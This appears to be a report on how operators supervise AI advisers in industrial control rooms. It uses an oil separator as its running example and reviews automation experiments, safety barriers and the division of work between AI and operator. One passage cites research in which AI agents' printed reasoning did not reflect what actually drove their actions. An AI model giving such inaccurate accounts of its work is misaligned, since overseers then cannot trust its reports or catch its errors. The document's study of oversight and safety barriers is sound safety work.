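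A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information (the second stage) to selecting an action (the third stage).

Suppliers use the term "decision support" both for tools that inform the operator and for tools that select an action. A flow forecast leaves the operator to choose the set point, but a recommended set point already selects the action, even in advisory mode, where the operator can refuse it. Keeping an AI "only advisory" therefore does not necessarily prevent the decline in error detection and reaction, and a forecast could be safer than a recommendation even when both come from the same model.

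Passive processing could explain a boundary at this point. The operator has to think about how the vessel will behave to interpret a forecast or choose a number, but not to accept one. Endsley and Kaber's result suggests a further loss when the operator also stops carrying out actions. The two findings are compatible, since an operator could lose some awareness when the recommendation appears and more when the software starts applying it.

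The exact location of the boundary is less certain than the overall trade-off. The boundary is a pattern across experiments with different tasks, and nobody has shown that a sharp drop occurs at the same point in every control room. The trade-off is also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex work settings, and some experiments in simulated control rooms have contradicted those findings.

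A company can easily miss the trade-off in its own figures, because routine improvements show up on every shift, while a slow recovery shows up only when the automation fails. If it failed once in a year, that year's averages would mostly reflect performance during normal operation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the operator's job harder. She argued that designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate as many tasks as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including handling unusual situations that nobody foresaw.

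Markussen and colleagues make the same point about safety-critical systems. If a system cannot detect some dangerous conditions, it cannot always bring itself to a safe state. The operator is then left with a possibly arbitrary set of tasks and little support for doing them. At the separator, the AI handles ordinary variations in flow, and the operator is responsible for the sand, the failed sensor and anything else the developers did not include.

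Dealing with such situations takes practice and an up-to-date understanding of the plant. Operators used to get both from running it every day. Automation removes that daily work, and with it the experience that the remaining tasks require. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more a system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness decline, and the less prepared the operator is when it matters most.

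Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in asking a person to judge whether an automatic controller is working properly when the company installed it because it does the job better than a person. The separator's AI may combine data from a dozen wells to calculate its set point. The operator cannot repeat that calculation and can only judge whether the result looks plausible.

Automation can make a plant safer overall even if its operators become much worse at handling disturbances. Suppose that operators who run the separator by hand face 20 serious disturbances a year and control 95 per cent of them, leaving one uncontrolled. An AI system then handles 18 of the 20. The operators, now out of practice, control only 70 per cent of the remaining two, so an average of 0.6 disturbances a year go uncontrolled instead of one.

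If the AI handles only 15 of the 20 disturbances, the same operators fail to control an average of 1.5 of the remaining five each year. The plant is then worse off, even though the software handles three-quarters of all disturbances. These figures are invented, and they probably understate the operators' failures, because the disturbances that software cannot handle are likely to be the difficult ones. Whether automation makes up for the decline in human performance depends on how many disturbances it leaves to the operators, and companies rarely know that number when they buy the software.

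### What AI adds

Markussen and colleagues consider these older problems equally relevant to AI. They also identify new ones, such as behaviour that changes over time, a shortage of data on faults, results that are hard to understand, and convincing language. Recent research on people who supervise AI is relevant to some of these concerns, but it was done outside industry, mainly in programming.

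People learn when to rely on a system by working with it. If a supplier updates the software, or if the software keeps learning while in use, what the operator has learned may no longer be true. An AI system can also become less accurate without changing. If the wells begin to produce more water than they did in the training data, the same model may recommend worse set points than it did before.

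No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people supervise a system whose behaviour changes with updates. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught more failures when reliability kept changing, but it changed every ten minutes, so the finding may not apply to software that a supplier updates twice a year. Such software behaves consistently for months, long enough for operators to settle into a routine, and then changes in ways they may not notice.

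Errors on rare events are a more immediate concern. Plants usually have a great deal of data from normal operation and little from faults, accidents and other abnormal states, so an AI system has the least to learn from in the situations where the operator most needs help. Its recommendations in those situations may still look as precise as any others.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find plausible errors. After their interviews, they had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes code on its own. The code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check detected in two others, and contained an error that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers told participants beforehand that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

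Participants found and corrected only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where an error remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory check, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to look again. In 40 cases they tested for a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these the test produced evidence of the error. They recognised the error in 30 of those 35 cases and corrected it in 26. They corrected two other errors without such a test.

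One task required a program to add up charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The corresponding mistake at the separator would be to check only that the level matches the AI's set point, which shows that the controller works but not whether the set point is right.

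A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is tentative. If it holds, it fits the 1993 finding that people check less when a system behaves consistently.

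It is hard to say whether process operators would do better or worse than the participants. A third of the programming tasks contained a silent error, far more than an operator should ever encounter, and the participants knew that errors were possible, both of which should have helped them. They could also study code that didn't change as they read it, unlike the level in a separator. But some treated the tasks as low stakes, and most were not expert programmers.

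### Reasoning and language

Users cannot always catch plausible errors by reading the reasoning behind an answer. With many AI systems, they may be unable to understand or predict how inputs relate to outputs. Some agents print an account of their reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such accounts did not reflect what had actually determined the agent's actions. The programming experiment shows that being able to inspect the work is not enough either. Participants could read every line of the code, but in five cases they had evidence of the error in front of them and did not understand what it meant.

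Operators can instead compare the AI's advice with measurements from the plant, but this works only if the measurements are right. Markussen and colleagues point out that poor data can mislead both the software and the operator. If a level sensor at the separator reads ten points too low, the AI calculates its set point from the wrong level, and an operator who consults the same sensor will see no discrepancy. A separate sensor would provide an independent check.

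When a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a plan, Markussen and colleagues expect its realistic wording to make people more inclined to agree with the plan than to examine it. Mitchell and colleagues provide some support, citing studies in which users mistook a fluent style, or the mere presence of references, for a sign of accuracy. However, theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and the studies concern chatbots. The separator's AI displays only a number, so its operators would face this problem only if the supplier added an assistant that explained the number in confident prose.

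Frequent approval requests create a related problem with any kind of AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Markussen and colleagues expect much the same of operators, who may become trained "button pushers" and no longer work as an independent safety barrier. If an operator accepted all 72 recommendations in a shift, the record of acceptances would not show whether the operator had considered them.

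Markussen and colleagues also worry that people who get used to AI's flaws in office software will be too relaxed about them in dangerous work. The programming experiment offers little support for this. People with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at correcting silent errors. Skill at the task made more difference. Beginners in the programming language corrected 17 per cent of the errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern agrees with Markussen and colleagues' view that a deep understanding of the process usually matters more for detecting an unsafe condition than an understanding of how the AI works.

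## What experiments in simulated control rooms found

Most of the evidence so far comes from flight simulations, programming tasks and laboratory problems. A few research groups have instead put people in front of a simulated process plant, started a fault and recorded what they did, which is closer to the work at the separator. The results are mixed on whether automated help reduces operators' situation awareness, and part of the disagreement is about how to measure it.

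### Measuring what an operator knows

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks about the process. For the separator, the questions could be how far open the oil outlet valve is (perception), whether more liquid is arriving than leaving (understanding), and where the level will be in five minutes (projection). The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

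SAGAT tests what operators remember, which isn't quite the same as the information they can use. An experienced operator may not remember a valve position because it takes only a second to look up, but with the screens blank, failing to recall it counts as a wrong answer. Freezing the simulation also interrupts the work, and it can't be done in a real plant.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on and the process running. The researcher asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. An operator who already knows a valve's position answers immediately, one who knows where to find it takes a little longer, and one who has lost track takes longer still. However, a question can alert the operator to a problem. An operator who has to report the valve's position will look at the valve, and may discover a blockage only because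 of the experiment. Questions also add work at busy moments.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves afterwards. They give ten ratings, usually from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four the supply of attention (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity), and three their understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and how familiar the situation was). The sums of these ratings give the score:

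situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose the operator at the separator fills in the SART form during the night when sand is slowly blocking the outlet. The level is steady at 50 per cent and everything seems fine, so the ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 6 for demand and 16 for supply, which gives a score of 15 − (6 − 16) = 25. After the alarm, the same operator's ratings add up to 12, 17 and 20, and the score falls to 15. The score was higher when the operator didn't know the valve was nearly fully open. People can't report what they don't know they are missing, so SART measures how confident they feel better than how much they know.

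### An AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI adviser in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students. One group had alarms, process displays and on-screen procedures, and the other had the same plus a box with suggestions from the AI. Everyone faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

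- The pressure control of the methanol tank fails and the flow of nitrogen into the tank stops. The participant has to switch to manual and set the flow by hand before the pressure falls too far.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup takes time to start, so the participant also has to slow the pump that draws methanol from the tank.
- A cooling system fails and alarms pour in. The obvious remedy doesn't work, and the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair.

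*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the adviser, whose main part is a probabilistic model of the plant built largely from physical equations. The model detects faults by checking for readings that are inconsistent with each other. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual readings and compares the product with the probability of all of them occurring together. A larger product indicates that the readings conflict.

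Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and the flow is very low 5 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide 4.75 per cent of the time. In the model, they coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time, because automatic control normally keeps the flow up. When both are observed together, the model searches for a fault that would make the combination likely, such as a failed control valve.

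The model next predicts the state of the plant minute by minute for ten minutes and compares the possible actions. For an action *a*, possible outcomes *h* and the evidence from the plant, it calculates the expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | evidence)

For each possible action, the main model multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It recommends the action with the highest total, which for the first fault was to switch to manual and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which had learned by trial and error, suggested exactly 5.6. The adviser shows such an exact value only if it lies within the main model's range. The participant reads the suggestion and operates the controls by hand, much like an operator with the separator's AI in advisory mode.

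### What the first report claimed

Abbas and colleagues averaged the results over the three faults. Participants with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. Both groups recovered the plant about equally well. However, the adviser group scored lower on overall performance and on both measures of situation awareness, SART and SPAM.

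It is hard to know how much of this to believe. Abbas and colleagues claim in the abstract that awareness increased, but write in the discussion that it was lower with the AI. They also describe overall performance as lower in the results and better in the discussion. The groups of 23 and 25 people add up to 48, but they give the total as 47. They report no significance tests of the differences between the groups, so any of them could be due to chance. In the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) repeat the total of 47 and the claim in the abstract that awareness increased, but warn in the introduction that awareness may fall.

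Another problem with the SART result is that the formula Abbas and colleagues print, demand minus supply, leaves out the understanding ratings and reverses the scale. With this formula, the separator operator would score −10 on the quiet night and −3 after the alarm. A higher score means a more demanding situation with less attention to spare. If they calculated the scores this way, the AI group's lower score does not indicate reduced awareness, and it would count in the AI's favour when converted to the standard scale.

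Their measure of how well people used the AI is also one-sided. They treated its recommended values as optimal and counted any deviation as the participant's error. That is reasonable as long as the advice is good, but someone who copies every value without thinking gets a perfect score, so it's not surprising that people who followed the advice closely performed better.

### The same experiment with significance tests

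Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed each fault separately and tested the differences. The table gives the average time from the start of the fault until participants switched the relevant control from automatic to manual. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Fault | Without AI (seconds) | With AI (seconds) | p-value |
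|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | Below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | Below 0.01 |
| Reactor cooling, with many alarms | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |

The gain on the two simpler faults is large. Part of it must come from earlier notice, because the adviser could announce a fault before the alarm sounded. The experiment can't separate this from the benefit of the recommended action, since the same box showed the cause, the consequences and the steps to take. An early warning alone might have achieved much of the improvement without choosing the action. A third group given only that warning would have been useful, because in the 2014 meta-analysis the harm seemed most likely once automation selected an action.

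Overall performance was also better with the AI on the first two faults and no different on the third. This contradicts the lower score in the first report. The two results would agree if Abbas and colleagues had coded the best performance as 1 and the worst as 3, but that is a guess.

The AI may have done some harm on the third fault. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines "response time" for this fault as how long a participant kept the reactor under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average of 788 seconds without the AI and 680 with it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Anyone who averages response times over all three faults and treats lower as better will mistake this result for an improvement.

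The evidence on workload is weaker than the researchers suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a noticeable reduction, but the overall score on the NASA questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration was lower with the AI. Heart rate was also somewhat lower, with borderline significance, in the 31 people whose smartwatch data the team analysed.

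### Did the adviser reduce situation awareness?

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. None of the ten SART ratings differed significantly between the groups, but the SPAM index was clearly lower with the AI, as were two of its three parts, monitoring and intervention. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

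This explanation is plausible and fits the idea of passive processing from the navigation experiment. The eye-tracking data also show that people with the AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, though some looked only at the suggestions and others checked them against the procedures.

The SPAM index is a doubtful measure. It averages scores for monitoring, planning and intervention, whereas ordinary SPAM relies on how quickly people answer. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the questions covered the current state of the plant, its future state, and how complex and changeable the situation seemed. The last of these resembles the demand part of SART. Abbas and colleagues found that participants with more alarms tended to have a higher workload and a higher SPAM index. If the index rises when a session gets busier, the group with fewer alarms may have scored lower partly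 because their sessions were quieter.

The lack of a difference in SART scores doesn't rule out a moderate loss of awareness either, because the experiment could easily have missed one. With 23 people in one group and 25 in the other, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The experiment gives some reason to suspect a loss, and a much better reason to believe that people reacted faster. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) have published the data, so other researchers could recalculate the SART scores with the standard formula.

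### Fewer alarms or more advice

The comparison with and without AI was part of a larger experiment. It had 92 volunteers in four groups, and Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had the basic control room, the second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI adviser.

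The AI adviser made the most difference on the two simpler faults. Participants who had it got fewer alarms on both, and on the nitrogen fault they also set the controls more accurately and kept the plant in a safer state. On the reactor fault, which set off a flood of alarms, the only significant effect was that they acknowledged more alarms. The share of people who failed did not differ significantly on any of the three faults, and the adviser mostly made people faster at problems that those without it also solved.

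Better alarms helped operators where the AI did not. With the reactor fault, fewer people in the second group than in the first let the temperature reach its highest alarm limit (p = 0.034), and the second group kept control for longer (p = 0.002). Amazu and colleagues ran 31 such tests for this comparison, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance, and the first result is weak on its own. The evidence that the second group kept control for longer is stronger. A company that wants to help operators through alarm floods should probably improve its alarms before buying an AI adviser.

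Abbas and colleagues propose that AI could also offer to take over in these situations when a person is about to fail. They trained a model on the process data and the participants' actions to predict such failures, and report 95.8 per cent accuracy for the alarm flood. They haven't yet tried it on operators at work, and an offer to take over would raise all the problems of the previous section when the operator is already struggling.

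An older experiment had similar gains and a similar gap. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to find the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. As Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out, the study did not measure situation awareness. Such an experiment can find only the benefits of a support system, because the expected drawbacks are in what people know and in what happens when the system fails.

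In the formaldehyde plant experiment, the plant failed but the AI adviser kept working correctly, so the experiment cannot show how people cope with wrong advice or with losing advice they have got used to. The adviser also gave short instructions and a number, and was not a language model, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that discusses the fault in fluent prose.

### When the aid disappears or gets it wrong

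Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch tested both kinds of failure in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that kept the cabin air breathable. When a fault occurred, they had to find the cause and repair it while doing other tasks. Some worked without help. The others had one of three aids, which diagnosed the fault, diagnosed it and recommended what to do, or diagnosed it and carried out the repair.

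While the aids worked, people handled both the faults and their other tasks better with them than without, and reported less workload. The size of the benefit depended on the degree of automation. When the researchers then took the aids away, people who had used the most automated one had trouble going back to manual work. Users of the other two aids did not show this problem.

Some people followed wrong diagnoses without checking them properly, regardless of the degree of automation. An aid that only named the fault misled people much as did one that also repaired it.

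The two results suggest that operators who keep setting the separator level themselves, with the AI only advising, will be better able to manage when the AI is out of service. But advisory mode gives them no particular protection against a wrong recommendation. A company that keeps its AI advisory as a safety measure may be more worried about wrong recommendations than about losing the AI.

In a second experiment, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. The researchers also found that people accept a wrong diagnosis in different ways. Some don't check every reading that would expose it, some see the contradiction but explain it away, and others look at the right reading without taking it in.

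The last two make it hard to assess how well operators check. Eye-tracking or a log of opened displays would show that the operator had examined the outlet valve, but not whether the operator had understood what its position meant. Some participants in the programming experiment also missed the meaning of what they had examined.

### The case against the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning tested their doubts about such findings in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), an experiment in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through realistic simulator scenarios with varying degrees of automation. Higher automation did not bring the loss of awareness or the poorer handling of problems that the laboratory results predict.

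There are good reasons to take this seriously. A student who learns a simulation in a few hours has little to fall back on except the aid, whereas a licensed operator has years of training, procedures for abnormal conditions, and a detailed idea of how the plant should behave. The automated function may be nearly the whole job in a laboratory task, so automating it leaves little to do. In a nuclear plant it is one of many systems, and the operator still has to follow the process to run the rest. The field studies of nuclear operators also make it believable that they stay engaged with the process.

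People use the trade-off to decide how much to automate in real plants. If it disappears among trained operators in a realistic simulator, designers who hold back useful automation to protect operators' awareness may lose its benefits without making operators any more aware.

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues responded in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is their name for the trade-off, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They argue that the nuclear experiment used automation poorly suited to testing the effect, lacked a measure of routine performance, and did not measure situation awareness appropriately. They also point out that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off, and that the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

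Sample size is a serious problem for all such research, because licensed operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive. If ten crews each work with two levels of automation, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference between the levels is about as large as the standard deviation of that difference across crews. It would often miss a smaller effect. A null result from a small experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate loss, even if the simulator is excellent.

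Teamwork could also account for part of the result. Nuclear operators work in crews, and a colleague may notice what the person closest to the automation has missed. An experiment that left out this protection would be less realistic. But at the separator, only one of the two operators watches the process, so the protection may be weaker there than in a nuclear control room.

The kind of failure probably matters most. The predicted trade-off applies when the automation itself fails and people have to do its work. A difficult plant fault with working automation tests something else, as the formaldehyde experiment shows. An obvious failure is also much easier to handle than one that nobody notices, such as a plausible but wrong set point, so trained operators could handle the first very well and still miss the second.

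*Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation* (Ramos, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) proposes an experiment for the oil and gas industry that would come closer to testing this. Participants would supervise the water level in a refinery boiler, which is normally 50 per cent. The automation would work properly long enough for them to trust it. Then the level would start to fall as if the boiler were leaking, and the alarm would not sound, but the level display and the trend would still be correct. The researchers would measure how quickly participants responded and whether they responded correctly.

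Such an experiment could settle much of the dispute if it used licensed operators and replaced the alarm with an AI adviser. Until one is run, the nuclear result is a good reason not to assume that every increase in automation harms a skilled crew, but it is weak evidence that the crew will notice when an AI is wrong. The life-support experiments provide better evidence on that question, even though the participants were students.

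| Experiment | Participants | Task | Type of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues (2012) | 32 graduate students | Find the right procedure in a nuclear plant | Plant fault | Fewer errors and faster decisions with support; awareness not measured |
| Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) | Engineering students | Repair a spacecraft's life-support system | Aid unavailable, or its diagnosis wrong | Trouble returning to manual work after the most automated aid; wrong diagnoses misled people at every degree of automation |
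| Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) | Licensed nuclear operators | Realistic scenarios in a nuclear simulator | Critics dispute that the automation suited the test | No trade-off |
| Abbas and colleagues, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, Amazu and colleagues | Mostly chemical engineering students | Recover a formaldehyde plant | Plant fault while the AI adviser kept working | Faster on two simpler faults, no clear gain in an alarm flood; awareness lower on SPAM but not on SART |

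## Deciding what the AI does and what the operator does

The labels "advisory" and "automatic" are too coarse for deciding how to use an AI system. One system can do several tasks, and in the experiments the harm depended on which part of the task the software did and how it failed. A company therefore has to divide the work between the AI and the operator function by function, and decide at the same time what will catch the AI's errors.

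### A procedure in four steps

The four-stage scheme can describe a division of work, but it can't show whether the division is safe. Markussen and colleagues provide a test for that. For a barrier to work whatever caused the problem, they write, someone or something has to detect the unsafe condition independently of the system that contains the AI, and early enough for the barrier to have an effect. The scheme and the test together give this procedure:

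1. List the functions that the plant needs, such as choosing a set point or closing the inlet.
2. For each function, decide whether the system or the operator gathers the data, interprets it, decides and acts.
3. For each stage that the AI performs, ask how anyone would detect an error without the AI.
4. If nobody could, change the division or add a barrier, and repeat the third step.

The list of functions should reflect what operators do. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) recommends a safety-critical task analysis, a systematic study of the tasks in which a mistake could cause an accident and the information those tasks require. Companies often leave such work too late. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 people about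 two automated drilling projects, neither of which had made task analysis a priority. Human factors specialists told the researchers that their work often comes in the last 10 per cent of a project, when there is little room to change the basic design. In an earlier project, a drilling crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot that developers had built without involving users properly, and the robot was sent back to land.

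For the second step, Johnsen and Park point to Fitts's list, a classic comparison of what people and machines each do well. The list is useful for a first draft, but whichever does a task better may also make errors that nobody else can see. The separator's AI probably predicts the flow from the wells better than any operator, so the operator can't tell when a prediction is wrong.

A useful answer to the third question names a measurement and the person or device that will react to it. "The operator will notice" isn't enough. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's results with those of a different technology, such as a simulator without AI, or looking for signs of trouble in the process itself. The AI's confidence display does not count as a check, nor does a colleague who reads the same faulty sensor.

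Changing how work is divided between the AI and the operator can be expensive. According to Markussen and colleagues, adding AI to a control or advisory function may force a company to replace a manually activated safety function with an automatic one, which requires more sensors and more advanced logic. A company that compares only the price of the software with the expected gain will miss this cost.

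### Four ways to divide a decision

The most cautious option is to let the AI organise information and leave the decision to the operator. At the separator, the AI would forecast the flow from the wells and the operator would work out the set point. The 2014 meta-analysis supports this choice. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, to relate the degree of automation to how well people performed after the automation broke down. The average over nine experiments was −0.34, so more automation generally went with poorer performance. The average was −0.90 in experiments that compared automation that stops at analysing information with automation that goes on to select an action. However, the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both by the same three researchers.

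An AI that only organises information provides less of the benefit of automation and leaves the operator with more to do at busy moments. It can still mislead, as the diagnosis-only aid did in the life-support experiments.

An AI that recommends an action saves the operator more work. If the advisory software is separate from the control system, the operator can also see the effects of bad advice through the control system's own sensors and use that system to correct them. Markussen and colleagues describe this as a possible independent barrier, but add that if the control system raises no alarm, catching bad advice depends entirely on how well the operator understands the process. The main argument against recommendations is that people come to accept them routinely.

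The third option is an AI that acts unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. This spares the operator dozens of approvals per shift, and it suits situations where doing nothing is dangerous, such as when a standby pump has to start. But it also means that recommendations the operator ignores take effect. The operator in the earlier example ignores a fifth of the recommendations and catches 90 per cent of the errors in the rest. If every change needs approval, the ignored recommendations lapse, and 8 per cent of the wrong ones take effect. With a veto, the total rises to 28 per cent, so three and a half times as many errors reach the separator even though the operator is equally attentive.

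Requiring approval has a drawback too, because a fifth of the correct recommendations also lapse. This matters little if the existing set point is safe. A veto makes more sense when waiting is riskier than acting on a wrong recommendation.

Finally, control can pass back and forth between the AI and the operator, which researchers call adaptive automation. The handover can depend on workload, with the AI taking over the set points when alarms pile up, or follow a schedule, with the operator running the separator by hand for part of each shift. Workload-based handover helps operators when they are busiest, but they lose track of the process when they most need to understand it and have to catch up later. A schedule is predictable and gives operators regular practice, but it may reduce production.

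The designer also has to settle who decides when to switch control and which functions are transferred, two questions that Clamann (2003) treats as central in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*. Some drilling systems already shift control without good planning. Interviewees told Holen and colleagues that systems switched themselves off when they reached their operating limits, leaving the driller to decide what to do next with impaired situation awareness. The interviewees thought it would be a long time before systems could give real help with that decision.

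### Is a middle level safest?

A common recommendation is to choose a middle level of automation that helps people but keeps them involved. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reports one of the main tests of this idea. They divided a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both.

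People performed best in normal operation when the computer carried out the chosen action, but this also made recovery harder when the automation failed. When the computer selected the option, people reported a lower workload and had better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving the task to either one. This counts against a separator screen where the operator adds alternatives to the AI's list of suggestions.

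Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation in this experiment, contrary to the usual expectation. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the correlation between the two was +0.60 for this experiment and −0.84 for Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, with an average of −0.29 over eleven experiments. The results vary too much to predict the effect on a particular plant from the degree of automation alone.

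The correlation with recovery after a failure was only 0.03 in the 1999 experiment, even though people recovered less well when the computer carried out the actions. Both results can be true if recovery depends more on which functions the computer takes over than on how many. The meta-analysis found no middle level that gives the benefits of automation without making recovery worse, and it recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

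The evidence on shifting control is thinner. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation on tasks of this kind, describes scheduled periods of manual control as a way to help people monitor better once the automation resumes. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied intermediate levels and shifting control together. Awareness rose slightly with the degree of automation (+0.26), and recovery showed no consistent relation to it (0). These figures describe how much the computer did, not how often control passed between it and the operator, so a company cannot use them to choose between one hour of manual control per shift and three.

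### Four strategies for software that will fail

None of these ways of dividing the work eliminates the AI's errors, so the company also has to limit the harm an error can cause. Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies for managing the risk from control software and consider them equally relevant to AI.

| Strategy | How it works | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent control function | Keeps the process safe when the normal controls fail and a complete stop would be dangerous | A separate way of holding a floating rig in position | An operator may have to notice the fault and take over by hand |
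| Independent safety function | Overrules the normal controls and shuts the process down | The separator's inlet closes at 85 per cent | Automatic activation requires a measurable sign of danger |
| Operational restriction | Limits the harm if the other barriers fail | Nobody may enter an area where drilling machinery is moving | Keeps people out of danger but does not save the well |
| High-integrity control | Strict development makes the control function itself dependable enough | Flight controls | Takes a great deal of expertise and money |

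The first three strategies assume that control software will sometimes fail. The Norwegian petroleum and maritime industries rely on combinations of them. The fourth is typical of aviation, railways and cars, where manufacturers can spread the cost of development over many identical products. Markussen and colleagues consider it by far the most demanding and note that few people in Norway have experience with it.

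An automatic safety function makes the use of AI much easier to justify. If pressure, temperature and level are enough to describe the limits of safe operation, and separate sensors shut the process down when it reaches them, the company only has to keep the AI from steering so close to the limits that it causes needless shutdowns. It does not have to prove that the AI always chooses well. This argument works for the level in the separator, but not for a danger that no sensor can register. Markussen and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as control functions take on more complicated work.

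### When only the operator can notice the fault

Operators activate many safety barriers by pressing a button. If no alarm sounds, the operator has to notice a small deviation among normal readings, realise that it is dangerous and press the button in time. A fault in the control system can also distort those readings.

Industry standards quantify this weakness using a barrier's risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the probability that the barrier fails when needed. For a barrier that a person must activate, the standards recommend assuming a factor of no more than 10, which means the person succeeds nine times out of ten. They also require a company to assume that ordinary control software, developed without a Safety Integrity Level, will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years.

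With only an operator as a barrier, the company can therefore claim at best about one accident in 100 years. If its limit for a burst vessel is one in 10,000 years, it falls short by a factor of 100. The company could close that gap with an automatic shutdown that reduces the risk by a factor of 100, but not by telling the operators to be more careful.

Even a factor of 10 is generous for the example operators. At the start of the vigilance example, the operator caught 90 per cent of wrong recommendations, which gives a factor of 10. After adopting the stricter criterion, the same operator caught 73 per cent, a factor of 3.7. For subtler errors, of which the operator caught 44 per cent, the factor would be 1.8. These figures cover only noticing the error, and the operator still has to respond correctly and in time.

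A button that switches off the AI does not solve the problem, particularly if it runs on the same computer. Suppose the separator's AI and its "off" button share a server that overheats. The AI sends a wrong set point, and the server then stops responding, so clicking the button does nothing. Markussen and colleagues therefore say that an override on the same hardware as the AI cannot count as an independent barrier, whatever caused the unsafe condition.

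The switch should instead be in the control system, on separate hardware, and should make that system reject anything the AI sends. The last set point then stays in force until the operator enters a new one. The switch no longer depends on the shared server, but the operator still has to realise that the AI is wrong before using it.

### More automatic barriers, or people who can intervene

Because operators may not recognise when a barrier is necessary, Markussen and colleagues urge the industry to explore further automating independent barriers and automatically detecting unsafe conditions caused by AI. Advocates of meaningful human control, including Johnsen and Park, put more emphasis on designing systems so that people can intervene. Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as people's ability to control a system to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limitations. They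 consider this concept more useful than the human oversight that EU law requires for high-risk AI, because it covers the design of the technology and the organisation as well as the person watching.

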